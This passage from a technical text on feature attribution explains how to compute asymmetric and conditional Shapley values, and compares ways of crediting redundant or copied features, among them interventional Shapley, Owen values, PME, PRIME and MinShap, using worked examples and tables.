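The formula for an asymmetric Shapley value averages over every allowed ordering of the features, and there can be billions of these orderings. It also requires the value $v(S)$ of each set of features that the orderings pass through. Under the conditional value function, each $v(S)$ is an average that we have to estimate from data. Restricting the orderings usually leaves fewer orderings to average over and fewer values to estimate, but it can also make the credits more sensitive to errors in those estimates.

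### Sets instead of orderings

The set version of the Shapley formula groups all orderings that put the same features before a given one. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) groups the allowed orderings in the same way. The feature's credit is then the weighted average of what it adds to the set before it in each group, where a group's weight is its share of the allowed orderings.

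The exact method works for causal graphs that are rooted trees, in which every feature except the root has exactly one direct cause. A feature's direct and indirect causes always come before it and its effects always come after it, so the groups of orderings differ only in which unrelated features come before it.

Suppose age affects schooling and health, schooling affects occupation, and health affects blood pressure and sick days. A causes-first rule allows 20 orderings of these six features. For schooling, they form five groups:

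| Features before schooling | Orderings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| age | 8 | 0.4 |
| age, health | 6 | 0.3 |
| age, health, blood pressure | 2 | 0.1 |
| age, health, sick days | 2 | 0.1 |
| age, health, blood pressure, sick days | 2 | 0.1 |

In the first row, schooling comes second. The three health features can follow in two orders, and occupation can take any of four positions among them, so there are eight orderings. If schooling adds 3 to the prediction when only age is known and 1 when health is also known, its credit is the weighted average $0.4\times3+0.6\times1=1.8$.

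We can also count the groups without listing the orderings. Let $c(y)$ be the number of ways in which feature $y$ and its effects can be partly known. If $y$ has no effects, it is either known or not, so $c(y)=2$. Otherwise

$$c(y)=1+\prod_{z}c(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the direct effects of $y$. The 1 stands for the case in which $y$ is unknown, and so are all its effects. For health this gives $1+2\times2=5$, the number of rows in the table. Applied to the root, the same formula counts every set that any allowed ordering passes through. Here that is $1+3\times5=16$ of the 64 possible sets, so 16 values of $v$ are enough to calculate all six credits.

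The method can greatly reduce computation. Companeetz and colleagues tested it on Child, a network from a public repository. Child has $7.41\times10^{11}$ allowed orderings but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average, and their program found all the groups in less than a second. The groups depend only on the causal graph, so an analyst can reuse them after retraining the model.

Companeetz and colleagues prove that a tree with depth $h$ and $l$ leaves has at most $h^l+1$ groups per feature. The number of leaves matters more than the depth, so shallow trees can have many groups, although the paper concludes that they have few. In the shallowest kind of tree, the root directly causes all the other features. With 21 features, each feature other than the root has $2^{19}=524{,}288$ groups, because the other 19 can come before or after it in any combination. A chain of 21 features is much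 deeper but has only one allowed ordering.

If the order restriction arranges the features in layers of $n_1,n_2,\dots$ features, the number of feature sets to evaluate is $1+\sum_k(2^{n_k}-1)$. The order that Frye and colleagues use for census data has layers of four and eight features, so it requires 271 of the 4,096 possible sets.

### When fixing the root makes the calculation easy

Grouping doesn't help much when one root causes all the other features, but Companeetz and colleagues show that such a case can still be easy to compute when the distribution is naive Bayes, meaning that the other features are independent of one another once the root is known. A disease and its symptoms are a common example.

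Ordinary conditional Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for this distribution, even if the model uses only one feature. Companeetz and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Van den Broeck and others. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many ways of assigning true or false to a formula's variables make the formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Nobody knows how to solve one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time), and most computer scientists believe it is impossible.

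Suppose the model outputs whether the patient has the disease. If we know only some of the symptoms, $v(S)$ is the probability of disease given those symptoms. Each of these probabilities is easy to calculate, but the ordinary Shapley value combines them over exponentially many sets of symptoms. A causes-first order avoids these sets by revealing the disease first, which gives the disease all the credit.

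The general proof uses the same idea. Number the root as feature 1.

- The root always comes first, so its credit is $v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)$.
- Every other feature arrives when the root is already known. The remaining features are then independent, with probabilities $P(X_j\mid X_1=x_1)$, and can arrive in any order. Their credits are therefore the ordinary Shapley values of a model with independent inputs.
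- For decision trees, polynomial-time algorithms already exist for Shapley values with independent inputs. The root's credit needs only the model's average output, which we can find by multiplying the branch probabilities on the way to each leaf and weighting the leaves' outputs by the results.

The theorem also holds in the other direction. ASVs are easy to compute here only for models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute when the features are independent, so ASVs offer no general shortcut for neural networks. The proof also does not cover causes-last orders, which reveal the symptoms before the disease and therefore need the sets that a causes-first order avoids. The speed-up comes from calculating a different quantity, so it does not help an analyst who wants the ordinary Shapley value.

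### Sampling orderings

For graphs that aren't trees, or trees with too many groups, we can draw allowed orderings at random and average what each feature adds. Each allowed ordering must have the same chance of being drawn. In the schooling example, either schooling or health can follow age, but schooling does so in only 8 of the 20 orderings, so we have to choose it with probability 0.4 rather than 0.5.

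Sampling orderings uniformly, one feature at a time, requires counting the orderings that can follow each choice, which is intractable for general graphs. Companeetz and colleagues give an exact counting method for polytrees, in which features can have several direct causes but the links form no loops, even if we ignore their direction. For other graphs, they use an existing random-walk method that samples orderings almost uniformly.

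On the Child network, 1,000 sampled orderings gave an average relative error of about 8%, and drawing them took about a second. Relative errors were smaller for larger credits and worst when the true credit was close to zero. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many orderings.

These tests used small networks and decision trees. Companeetz and colleagues also removed links from the Child network to eliminate loops, so the results measure the method's speed on the simplified graph and don't test whether its explanations suit the original one.

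They also used the same network for both the causal graph and the probability distribution. As they acknowledge, this is justified only if the network's arrows represent causes, which a probability model doesn't guarantee. Because the network was known, they could also calculate the conditional averages exactly, with little work. With most real data, we have to estimate them.

### Three ways to estimate the conditional averages

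A generative model learns how the unknown features vary given the known ones. We sample the unknown features from this model many times, run the original model on each completed input and average the outputs.

The other two approaches use regression. The conditional average is the prediction of the model's output that minimizes expected squared error, so we can estimate it by training a second model to predict that output from the known features alone. We can either train one model for all sets by blanking out the unknown features, which is called a surrogate, or fit a separate model for each set.

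Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared these approaches on simulated data with eight features. The times for explaining 250 predictions show how differently the costs fall:

| Estimator | Models to fit | Training time | Time to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative (a variational autoencoder) | 1 | 1 minute | 38 minutes |
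| Surrogate (neural networks, two versions) | 1 | 7.5 and 14 hours | 2 seconds |
| Separate (projection pursuit regression) | 254 | 1.7 minutes | under 1 second |

The generative approach was slow in its final stage because it ran the original model almost 16 million times. Separate regression was quick here, but the number of models it has to fit doubles with each additional feature.

No approach was always the most accurate. The simulated features followed a normal distribution, and methods that assumed this usually did best. In the harder simulations, generative models did well among the other methods when correlations were low, and separate regressions did better at a correlation of 0.9. Surrogates were generally less accurate. Olsen and colleagues recommend regressions similar in form to the model we want to explain, since a linear regression, for example, can't reproduce the averages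 of a model with interactions.

TabPFN, a newer option, reduces the computation needed for separate regression. It is a neural network pretrained on over 100 million synthetic data sets, and it makes predictions from a new table without retraining. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests it on measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, with seven features and an average correlation of 0.89. The score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the estimate of $v(S)$, so lower is better. Separate regression with TabPFN scored 1.14, the best TabPFN surrogate 1.16 and a generative model 1.18. Assuming that the features were independent gave 8.68. For features this correlated, accounting for the correlation matters far more than the choice among the three approaches.

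Restricting the order changes this comparison, because separate regression then needs models only for the allowed sets. The EEG data has 178 readings, so fitting a model for every possible set is infeasible. Time order requires only 177 models, one for each recording length shorter than the full recording.

### How estimation errors affect copies

Take the model $2x_1$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, at the input $(1,1)$. The correct value is 2 whether we know either feature or both. With both known, $v$ is simply the prediction, so errors can occur only in the estimates for one feature. They affect the credits as follows:

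| Estimates of $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ | Equal weights | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (correct) | $(1,\,1)$ | $(2,\,0)$ | $(0,\,2)$ |
| 1.8 and 1.8 | $(1,\,1)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(0.2,\,1.8)$ |
| 1.8 and 2.2 | $(0.8,\,1.2)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,2.2)$ |
| 2 and 0 (correlation ignored) | $(2,\,0)$ | $(2,\,0)$ | $(2,\,0)$ |

In the second row, the estimator makes the same error for both copies. The errors cancel under equal weights, but with a fixed order the whole error goes to the second copy, which should get nothing. The symmetry axiom guarantees equal credit only if the estimates for the two copies agree. In the third row the errors differ, so the copies get unequal credit even under equal weights.

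The last row gives the marginal credits, whatever the order. An estimator that captures only part of the correlation gives results between the first row and the last, so the order appears to matter less than it should. The same errors affect near-copies, whose correct values are almost the same as those for exact copies.

The score used for the abalone data doesn't rule out such errors. *shapr* notes that the score's lowest possible value is unknown, so it can rank estimators but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. The score also measures errors in $v(S)$, which may cancel in the credits. In simulations, estimators with better scores tended to give more accurate ordinary Shapley values. This may not hold for a single order, which can lose the cancellation that equal weights provide, as the second row shows.

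### What shapr offers

The R package shapr specializes in conditional Shapley values and has supported asymmetric ones since version 1.0.0, released in November 2024. The change log of shapr (2026) lists 1.0.8, from January 2026, as the latest release. Version 1.0.4, from April 2025, fixed two minor bugs in the weighting of asymmetric values, so it would be sensible to recompute results from earlier versions. Python users can call the same functions through the wrapper shaprpy (2026).

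To request asymmetric values, the user sets one option and supplies the features, or groups of features, as a list of layers. All the estimators described above are available, and the package can sample allowed sets when there are too many to use. It can also combine a restricted order with the intervention-based value function of Heskes and colleagues, but then the regression estimators don't work.

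In the bike-rental example, Olsen reports that the order reduced the number of sets from 128 to 20. The run time fell from 34 seconds to 9 with one generative estimator and from 7 to 2 with separate regressions. The error score also fell by more than two-thirds, but this doesn't mean that the estimates improved, because 16 of the 20 allowed sets include the trend and both season variables, which leaves less to predict than in a typical set.

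The data also contain two near-copies, the temperature and the "feels like" temperature. The credit for both moved closer to zero under the causes-first order, because the trend and the season came first. But the two temperatures are in the same layer, so the order doesn't separate them.

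## Other ways of handling redundancy

Asymmetric Shapley values change only the weights on the orderings. An analyst who doesn't want copies to split credit equally can instead change the value function, the list of players, or one of the other axioms. To compare the results, we apply each method to $f=2x_1+x_3$ at an input of ones, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and the conditional Shapley values are $(1,1,1)$.

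### Changing the value function

Shapley values computed with the marginal value function satisfy all four axioms and give $(2,0,1)$, because the copies are not interchangeable in the marginal game. For the model $2x_2+x_3$ they give $(0,2,1)$. However, the marginal value function evaluates the model at inputs where the copies differ, which never happens in the data. Heskes and colleagues also note that marginal values capture only a feature's direct effect on the model. A genetic marker that acts only through later measurements gets no credit, however strongly it influences them.

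They propose an interventional value function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big].$$

We set the features in $S$ by hand and let the other features respond as they would in the world. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. Janzing and colleagues used the same notation to defend the marginal version, but in their account setting one input never changes another.

Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$, as the weather causes a thermometer reading. Leaving out $x_3$, which always adds 1, the expected predictions are:

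| Features set by hand | Model $2x_1+x_3$ | Model $2x_2+x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

In the first model, setting $x_2$ doesn't change the prediction, because the model doesn't use $x_2$ and $x_1$ doesn't depend on it. This makes $x_2$ a null player, and the credits are $(2,0,1)$. In the second model, setting $x_1$ also sets $x_2$, so setting either feature alone raises the prediction by 2, and setting the other then adds nothing. These two features are interchangeable, and the credits are $(1,1,1)$.

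Heskes and colleagues also split each credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when we replace the feature's value in the model's input and keep the distribution of the other unknown features fixed. The indirect part comes from the change in that distribution. In the second model, $x_1$'s credit is entirely indirect and $x_2$'s is entirely direct, so the split distinguishes the two features even though their total credits are equal.

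If a hidden factor causes both copies and neither copy causes the other, setting one does not change the other, so the interventional credits equal the marginal ones.

Heskes and colleagues regard this value function as a better way to use causal knowledge than dropping symmetry. Their argument uses a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. An output of 1 is $1/2$ above average, and each feature gets $1/4$. Adding a causal link of strength zero from the first feature to the second changes neither the data nor the model, but the causes-first credits jump to 0 and $1/2$. The interventional Shapley values stay at $1/4$ each. The jump is a real weakness of asymmetric values when features interact, because data can't distinguish a strength of zero from a very small one, so analysts can't reliably leave out links that have no effect.

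*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of value function to explain any outcome $Y$, whether a model's output or something in the world. In its example, age, education and seniority influence salary. Conditional Shapley values let a person's education change their expected age, but we can't change someone's age by granting them a degree. Marginal values, on the other hand, ignore the effect of education on seniority. Parafita and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero credit if it is neither a direct nor an indirect cause of $Y$, which agrees with the result for $x_2$ in the first model above.

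With $n$ features, this method can require $2^n$ interventional averages. Researchers previously had to derive a separate formula for each average and train models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model of all the variables and simulate the interventions in it. They still need the full causal graph, and they assume that every combination of feature values has a positive probability.

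Exact copies violate that assumption. If we are explaining a trained model, we can still run it on the combinations that never occur, but we can't do this for a real outcome. The outcomes $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$ would produce identical data, so we couldn't determine from any amount of data whether to report $(2,0,1)$ or $(1,1,1)$.

### Treating copies as one player

We can also prevent copies from diluting each other's credit by merging them into one player. The group Shapley value divides the prediction among groups of features, treating all features in a group as known or unknown together. The two copies add 2 and $x_3$ adds 1, whichever group comes first, so the groups get 2 and 1. Ten copies would also get 2 in total. In the product $x_1x_3$, the copies together get half of the credit, however many there are.

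The group's credit is 2 under both the marginal and conditional value functions, for both $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$, and at every correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because knowing both features always raises the expected prediction by 2. Retraining the model can change which copy it uses without changing the group's credit.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the group's credit among its members by averaging over the orderings that keep each group together. With the groups $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, these orderings are 123, 213, 312 and 321. Each copy comes before the other in half of them, so the credits are $(1,1,1)$. For the product $x_1x_3$, $x_3$ comes after the copies in half of the orderings and gets $1/2$, which leaves $1/4$ for each copy. The ordinary Shapley value gives $2/3$ to $x_3$ and $1/6$ to each copy.

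The Owen value is a random-order value because it puts equal weight on some orderings and none on the rest. It keeps symmetry within a group and between whole groups, but not between members of different groups. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that are each 1 or $-1$. All three are needed to predict the output, so when they all equal 1, the Shapley value gives each a credit of $1/3$. If we group the first two, the credits become $1/4$, $1/4$ and $1/2$. Grouping features that aren't redundant can reduce their credit for no good reason.

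So someone has to choose the groups, and correlations are an unreliable guide, as the rounded-temperature example showed. Correlation also isn't transitive. If $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.8, and so do $B$ and $C$, the correlation between $A$ and $C$ can be as low as 0.28. If an algorithm splits ten copies into two groups of five, each group gets a credit of 1, the same as $x_3$, and the dilution returns.

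### Sharing in proportion

The Shapley value splits the interaction between two players equally. A proportional rule splits it according to what each player achieves alone:

$$\phi_i=v(\{i\})+\frac{v(\{i\})}{v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})}\Big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\Big].$$

Herin and colleagues apply this idea to the variance of a model's output. They consider what we lose by removing features instead of what we gain by adding them. If $V(S)$ is the variance that the features in $S$ explain, the loss from removing a set $A$ is

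$$w(A)=V(N)-V(N\setminus A).$$

The proportional credits in the game $w$, divided by the total variance, are the proportional marginal effects (PME).

Take the model $Y=X_1$ with a proxy $X_2$ that the model doesn't use, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Removing $X_1$ alone loses 0.36 of the explained variance, because $X_2$ still explains 0.64. Removing $X_2$ alone loses nothing. Dividing the credit in proportion to these losses gives all of it to $X_1$ and none to the proxy. Using removal losses is essential, because applying the proportional rule to the variance that each feature explains alone would give $X_2$ $0.64/1.64=39\%$ of the credit, more than its Shapley effect of 32%.

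With more features, we imagine removing them one at a time and charging each for the loss at that moment. PME weights the removal orders by

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{w(\text{first }k\text{ features removed})}.$$

PME gives more weight to a removal order if its losses stay small for longer. If removing some features causes no loss, we replace the zero losses with a tiny number and let it shrink toward zero, so that all the weight goes to the orders that remove those features first. A proxy that the model doesn't use is therefore removed first and gets a share of zero. Herin and colleagues prove that, if no feature is an exact function of the others, PME gives zero to every feature in the largest set that the model can do without and a positive share to every other feature.

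In any one game, PME is a random-order value, but the game, not the analyst, determines the order weights. The weights for the sum of two games therefore differ from the weights for either game, so PME gives up linearity, though it keeps symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom. Herin and colleagues cite a replacement for linearity that requires the ratio of any two players' credits to equal the ratio of what each would get if the other were absent. The Shapley value satisfies a similar condition for differences instead of ratios. Linearity matters less here than for single predictions, because the variance of a sum of models isn't generally the sum of their variances.

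The proportional rule also separates inputs that the model does use. In the earlier model $Y=X_1+3X_2+X_3$, the Shapley effects of $X_2$ and $X_3$ become equal as their correlation approaches 1, but their PME shares approach $14.4/17$ and $1.6/17$. The ratio is 9 to 1 at every correlation below 1, because removing either input alone reduces the explained variance by its squared coefficient times the same factor, $1-\rho^2$.

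Foucault and colleagues compared the two measures on a program that calculates radiation doses to the brain and bone marrow from CT scans of children. They found that PME ranked the inputs more clearly and concluded that the measures complement each other. All eight inputs enter the dose formula, so the comparison doesn't show whether either measure detects inputs that a program never reads.

### Copies and near-copies under the proportional rule

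Exact copies fall outside the theorem about unread inputs, but the limiting rule still gives an answer. Either copy can go first at no cost, and the one that remains then pays for all the information they share. The two possibilities get equal weight. If the features have variance 1, the output's variance of 5 divides into $(2,2,1)$. The same calculation with our single prediction gives $(1,1,1)$. (PME is not defined for single predictions in general, because learning a feature can lower a prediction and the rule requires losses that are never negative.)

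PME also prevents dilution in the product $x_1x_3$. Removing the surplus copy first loses nothing, and the remaining two features split the credit equally. The credits at an input of ones are therefore $(1/4,1/4,1/2)$, as with the Owen value, but PME does not need predefined groups.

PME behaves less well near exact copies. In our example, it gives $(2,0,1)$ at every correlation below 1, even 0.99, and jumps to $(1,1,1)$ only when the copies become exact. This jump makes PME sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose the model is $Y=2X_1$, and $X_2$, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1$. Removing $X_1$ loses only 0.08 of the variance of 4. If estimation error makes the loss from removing $X_2$ appear to be 0.04 instead of zero (an error of 1% of the variance), $X_2$'s share rises from zero to a third.

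Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, try to make PME usable with noisy data. Herin and colleagues developed PME for deterministic models, where an unneeded input has a loss of exactly zero. Estimated losses are rarely exactly zero, and noise in the outcome makes every input seem necessary unless we subtract it. PME also requires the explained variance for all $2^n$ sets of features.

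Their version, PRIME, first searches for a small set of features that predicts as well as all of them, dropping a feature if the estimated loss is within an allowance for sampling error. It then calculates PME for the features it kept and gives the others zero. Cho and Joseph prove that this leaves the correct PME values unchanged if the search keeps every feature it needs and only one smallest sufficient set exists. They also estimate the losses more accurately by fitting a linear regression to the neighbours of each data point and measuring the remaining variance.

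They tested PRIME on a standard simulated function of five features, to which they added a proxy for each feature. These are the average relative errors in the credits when the underlying correlation between a feature and its proxy was 0.9:

| Data points | PME adjusted for noise | PRIME without the search | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.748 | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| 200 | 0.773 | 0.109 | 0.083 |
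| 500 | 0.843 | 0.058 | 0.045 |

Most of the improvement comes from better estimates of the losses, not from PRIME's search. The search mainly saves time by reducing the number of sets, from 1,024 to a median of 32 in the comparison with 100 data points.

Cho and Joseph also analyzed 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. PRIME ranked the water-to-binder ratio and the age of the concrete highest, while the earlier version of PME usually gave the ratio little importance. Cho and Joseph prefer PRIME's ranking because it agrees with engineering knowledge. That agreement is reasonable support for the ranking, but the data contain no independent measure of the correct shares.

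Once the search has removed one of two exact copies, it has to keep the other, which gets all the credit. PRIME therefore gives either $(2,0,1)$ or $(0,2,1)$ in our example. Cho and Joseph note in a supplement that keeping one of two identical inputs gives a different answer from calculating PME with both, and their theory excludes this case. In effect, PRIME drops symmetry between exact copies, and a detail of the algorithm decides which one gets the credit, with no causal or temporal reason for the choice.

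### Letting the credits miss the total

Two copies of a feature that each carry information worth 2 are together worth only 2, so a rule can't credit each copy with its full worth and still satisfy efficiency. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* notes the complaint that this axiom distorts importance when features are correlated or interact. It mentions an alternative by Verdinelli and Wasserman, who want the importance of a feature in a linear model to be its squared coefficient, whatever the correlations. For the sum of two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, this gives each feature an importance of 1, although the variance of the sum is 3.6.

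*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav et al., 2021) scores a feature by the largest amount it adds to any set of other features. Each copy adds 2 when it comes before the other, so the scores are $(2,2,1)$. Adding more copies can't lower any feature's score, because the sets that produced the maximum are still available. But a copy the model doesn't read scores as high as the original, and the scores here sum to 5 for a prediction of 3. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too large.

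WeightedSHAP, which Kwon and Zou introduced in 2022, is easy to confuse with asymmetric Shapley values, because both change the weights in the Shapley formula. WeightedSHAP changes the weights on the number of features already known, not on which features they are. It chooses these weights to improve a measure of performance, such as how quickly the highest-ranked features recover the prediction. With three features, let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the weights on sets of size 0, 1 and 2, with a sum of 1. A copy adds 2 to the empty set, 2 to one of the two sets of size 1, and nothing to the set of size 2. The credits are

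$$(2p_0+p_1,\;2p_0+p_1,\;1).$$

The attributions range from $(0,0,1)$ to $(2,2,1)$, and the Shapley value's equal weights give $(1,1,1)$. This rule gives up efficiency but keeps symmetry, so the copies always tie, and you can't credit one copy and not the other by tuning the weights.

### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti score a feature by the smallest amount it adds, the opposite extreme from Catav and colleagues. Their method, MinShap, gives $(0,0,1)$ in our example because each copy adds nothing once the other is known. They use it to select features, not to explain predictions. The scores measure how much a feature improves the prediction of an outcome, and this improvement is never negative if the predictions are the best possible.

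Let $VI_j^S$ be the amount feature $j$ adds to the set $S$. The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity:

$$VI_j^S=0\;\Rightarrow\;VI_j^T=0\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T.$$

In other words, a feature that adds nothing to some set must also add nothing to any larger set. Its contributions may otherwise rise or fall as we learn more. Under this condition, the main theorem states that

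$$\min_S VI_j^S=0\;\iff\;VI_j^{N\setminus\{j\}}=0.$$

A feature's smallest contribution is thus zero exactly when the feature is conditionally redundant, meaning that it adds nothing to the set of all other features. If the smallest contribution is zero, the feature adds nothing to some set, and the condition implies that it also adds nothing to the set of all other features. Conversely, if it adds nothing to the set of all other features, its smallest contribution is zero because no contribution is negative.

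Null monotonicity fails when features are informative only jointly. For example, if the outcome is the product $x_1x_2$ of independent features that are 1 or $-1$, MinShap discards both features, although together they determine the outcome. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features and that faithfulness holds, meaning that features are independent only if the causal graph requires it, never because effects happen to cancel.

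Diagnosis violates the second assumption. In the diabetes example, MinShap would discard breakfast, because it is informative only once we know the glucose level.

The theorem also means that MinShap ideally selects the same features as LOCO (leave one covariate out), an older method that leaves out each feature in turn and measures the loss. LOCO needs only each feature's contribution when it is added last, so the case for MinShap is that it gives more reliable results with limited data. MinShap draws random orderings, trains a model at each step and keeps a feature only if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a threshold.

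Using more orderings makes a redundant feature easier to detect, but it also creates more opportunities for a useful feature to look useless by chance. In the worst case, a redundant feature overlaps with every relevant feature and adds nothing only if it comes after all of them. With eight relevant features, this happens in a ninth of the orderings. The chance of missing the redundancy is then 0.3% with 50 orderings but 15% with 16, the number given by Zheng and Raskutti's rule of two orderings per relevant feature.

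### How well MinShap selects features

Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of outcome with 20 features and 3,000 data points, repeating each simulation 100 times. MinShap was more accurate than LOCO, the lasso (a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero) and a method that tests for conditional independence. They also measured stability by comparing pairs of repetitions, dividing the number of features selected in both by the number selected in either. MinShap's average stability ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the four outcomes, and LOCO's from 0.67 to 0.74.

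Stabilizing LOCO by running it on many random halves of the data raised its scores to between 0.72 and 1.00. MinShap's remaining advantage over this version was mostly speed.

These simulations provide little evidence about redundancy. In three of the four, Zheng and Raskutti specify correlations only between features that both affect the outcome. The simulations mainly test whether a method can distinguish relevant features from independent noise, not whether it can reject a proxy that carries the same information as a relevant feature.

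In data on 1,599 red wines, MinShap and LOCO mostly selected the same features and predicted quality about equally well, but MinShap's selections were more consistent. In data on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, MinShap with random forests typically kept only latitude, longitude and median income. The prediction error was about 9% higher than with the seven features that the test for conditional independence selected, so some of the discarded features were evidently not redundant. With boosted trees, MinShap kept a fourth feature and the gap was less than 1%.

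Zheng and Raskutti find that MinShap also misses many relevant features in small samples, where LOCO and the independence test do better. Their less demanding version requires a feature to contribute in most of the sampled orderings instead of all. This recovers some of the missed features, but the analyst must choose how many orderings are enough.

With exact copies, applying the rule literally would keep only $x_3$, the one feature with a positive score, and throw away four-fifths of the explained variance. The feature-by-feature definition of relevance assumes that only one smallest sufficient set exists, but here there are two, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* faces the same problem because it proposes, as a minimal axiom, that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds no information about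 the outcome once the others are known. It therefore assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggests removing repeated features or choosing a representative beforehand.

The same work also explains why analysts may reasonably disagree about how to score features that overlap only partly. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area contain some of the same information about its price. An analyst who wants to know what each feature adds to the other should lower their importance scores because of this overlap, but one who wants to know how useful each is for prediction shouldn't, because either can still be a good predictor.

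### The methods compared

The next table shows every rule applied to the same three features. The last column gives the result when the model uses $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a near-copy of it with a correlation of 0.99. We use the exact value of each game, not an estimate.

| Method | What it gives up | Copies, model reads $x_1$ | Copies, model reads $x_2$ | Near-copies, model reads $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
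| Conditional Shapley | – | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1.01,0.99,1)$ |
| Asymmetric, $x_1$ first | Symmetry | $(2,0,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| Marginal Shapley | Realistic inputs | $(2,0,1)$ | $(0,2,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| Interventional Shapley, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | Freedom from causal assumptions | $(2,0,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| Group Shapley | Separate credits | 2 for the copies, 1 for $x_3$ | 2 for the copies, 1 for $x_3$ | 2 for the near-copies, 1 for $x_3$ |
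| Owen value | Symmetry between members of different groups | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1.01,0.99,1)$ |
| PME | Linearity | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| PRIME | Linearity, and symmetry between exact copies | $(2,0,1)$ or $(0,2,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ or $(0,2,1)$ | $(2,0,1)$ |
| Largest contribution | Efficiency and linearity | $(2,2,1)$ | $(2,2,1)$ | $(2,1.98,1)$ |
| Smallest contribution (MinShap) | Efficiency and linearity | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0.02,0,1)$ |
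| WeightedSHAP | Efficiency | $(0,0,1)$ to $(2,2,1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ to $(2,2,1)$ | $(0.02,0,1)$ to $(2,1.98,1)$ |

Five of the methods can produce $(2,0,1)$ when the model reads $x_1$, but for different reasons. Only the marginal value function always credits the copy that the model reads. The interventional value function also gives a different result when the model reads the other copy, but it splits the credit when the model reads the effect. The other methods use the conditional game, which is identical for the two models when the copies are exact.

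The choice therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Method | Question it answers | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | Which inputs does the model's formula use? | It relies on the model's output for inputs that may never occur. |
| Interventional Shapley | What happens to the prediction if we change a feature and let its effects follow? | A wrong causal graph gives wrong credits, and the data may not reveal the error. |
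| Group Shapley and Owen value | How much does this kind of information matter? | The answer depends on who draws the groups. |
| PME and PRIME | Which inputs can we do without, and how should the others share the credit? | For near-copies, small errors in the estimated losses can move much of the credit. |
| Largest contribution | How much can this feature tell us in the most favourable case? | An unread copy scores as high as the feature that the model reads. |
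| Smallest contribution (MinShap) | Does this feature add something whatever else we know? | It can reject every copy of essential information, and features that are useful only together. |
| WeightedSHAP | Which set sizes give the most useful ranking for a chosen measure of performance? | Exact copies still tie, and another measure of performance can change the credits. |
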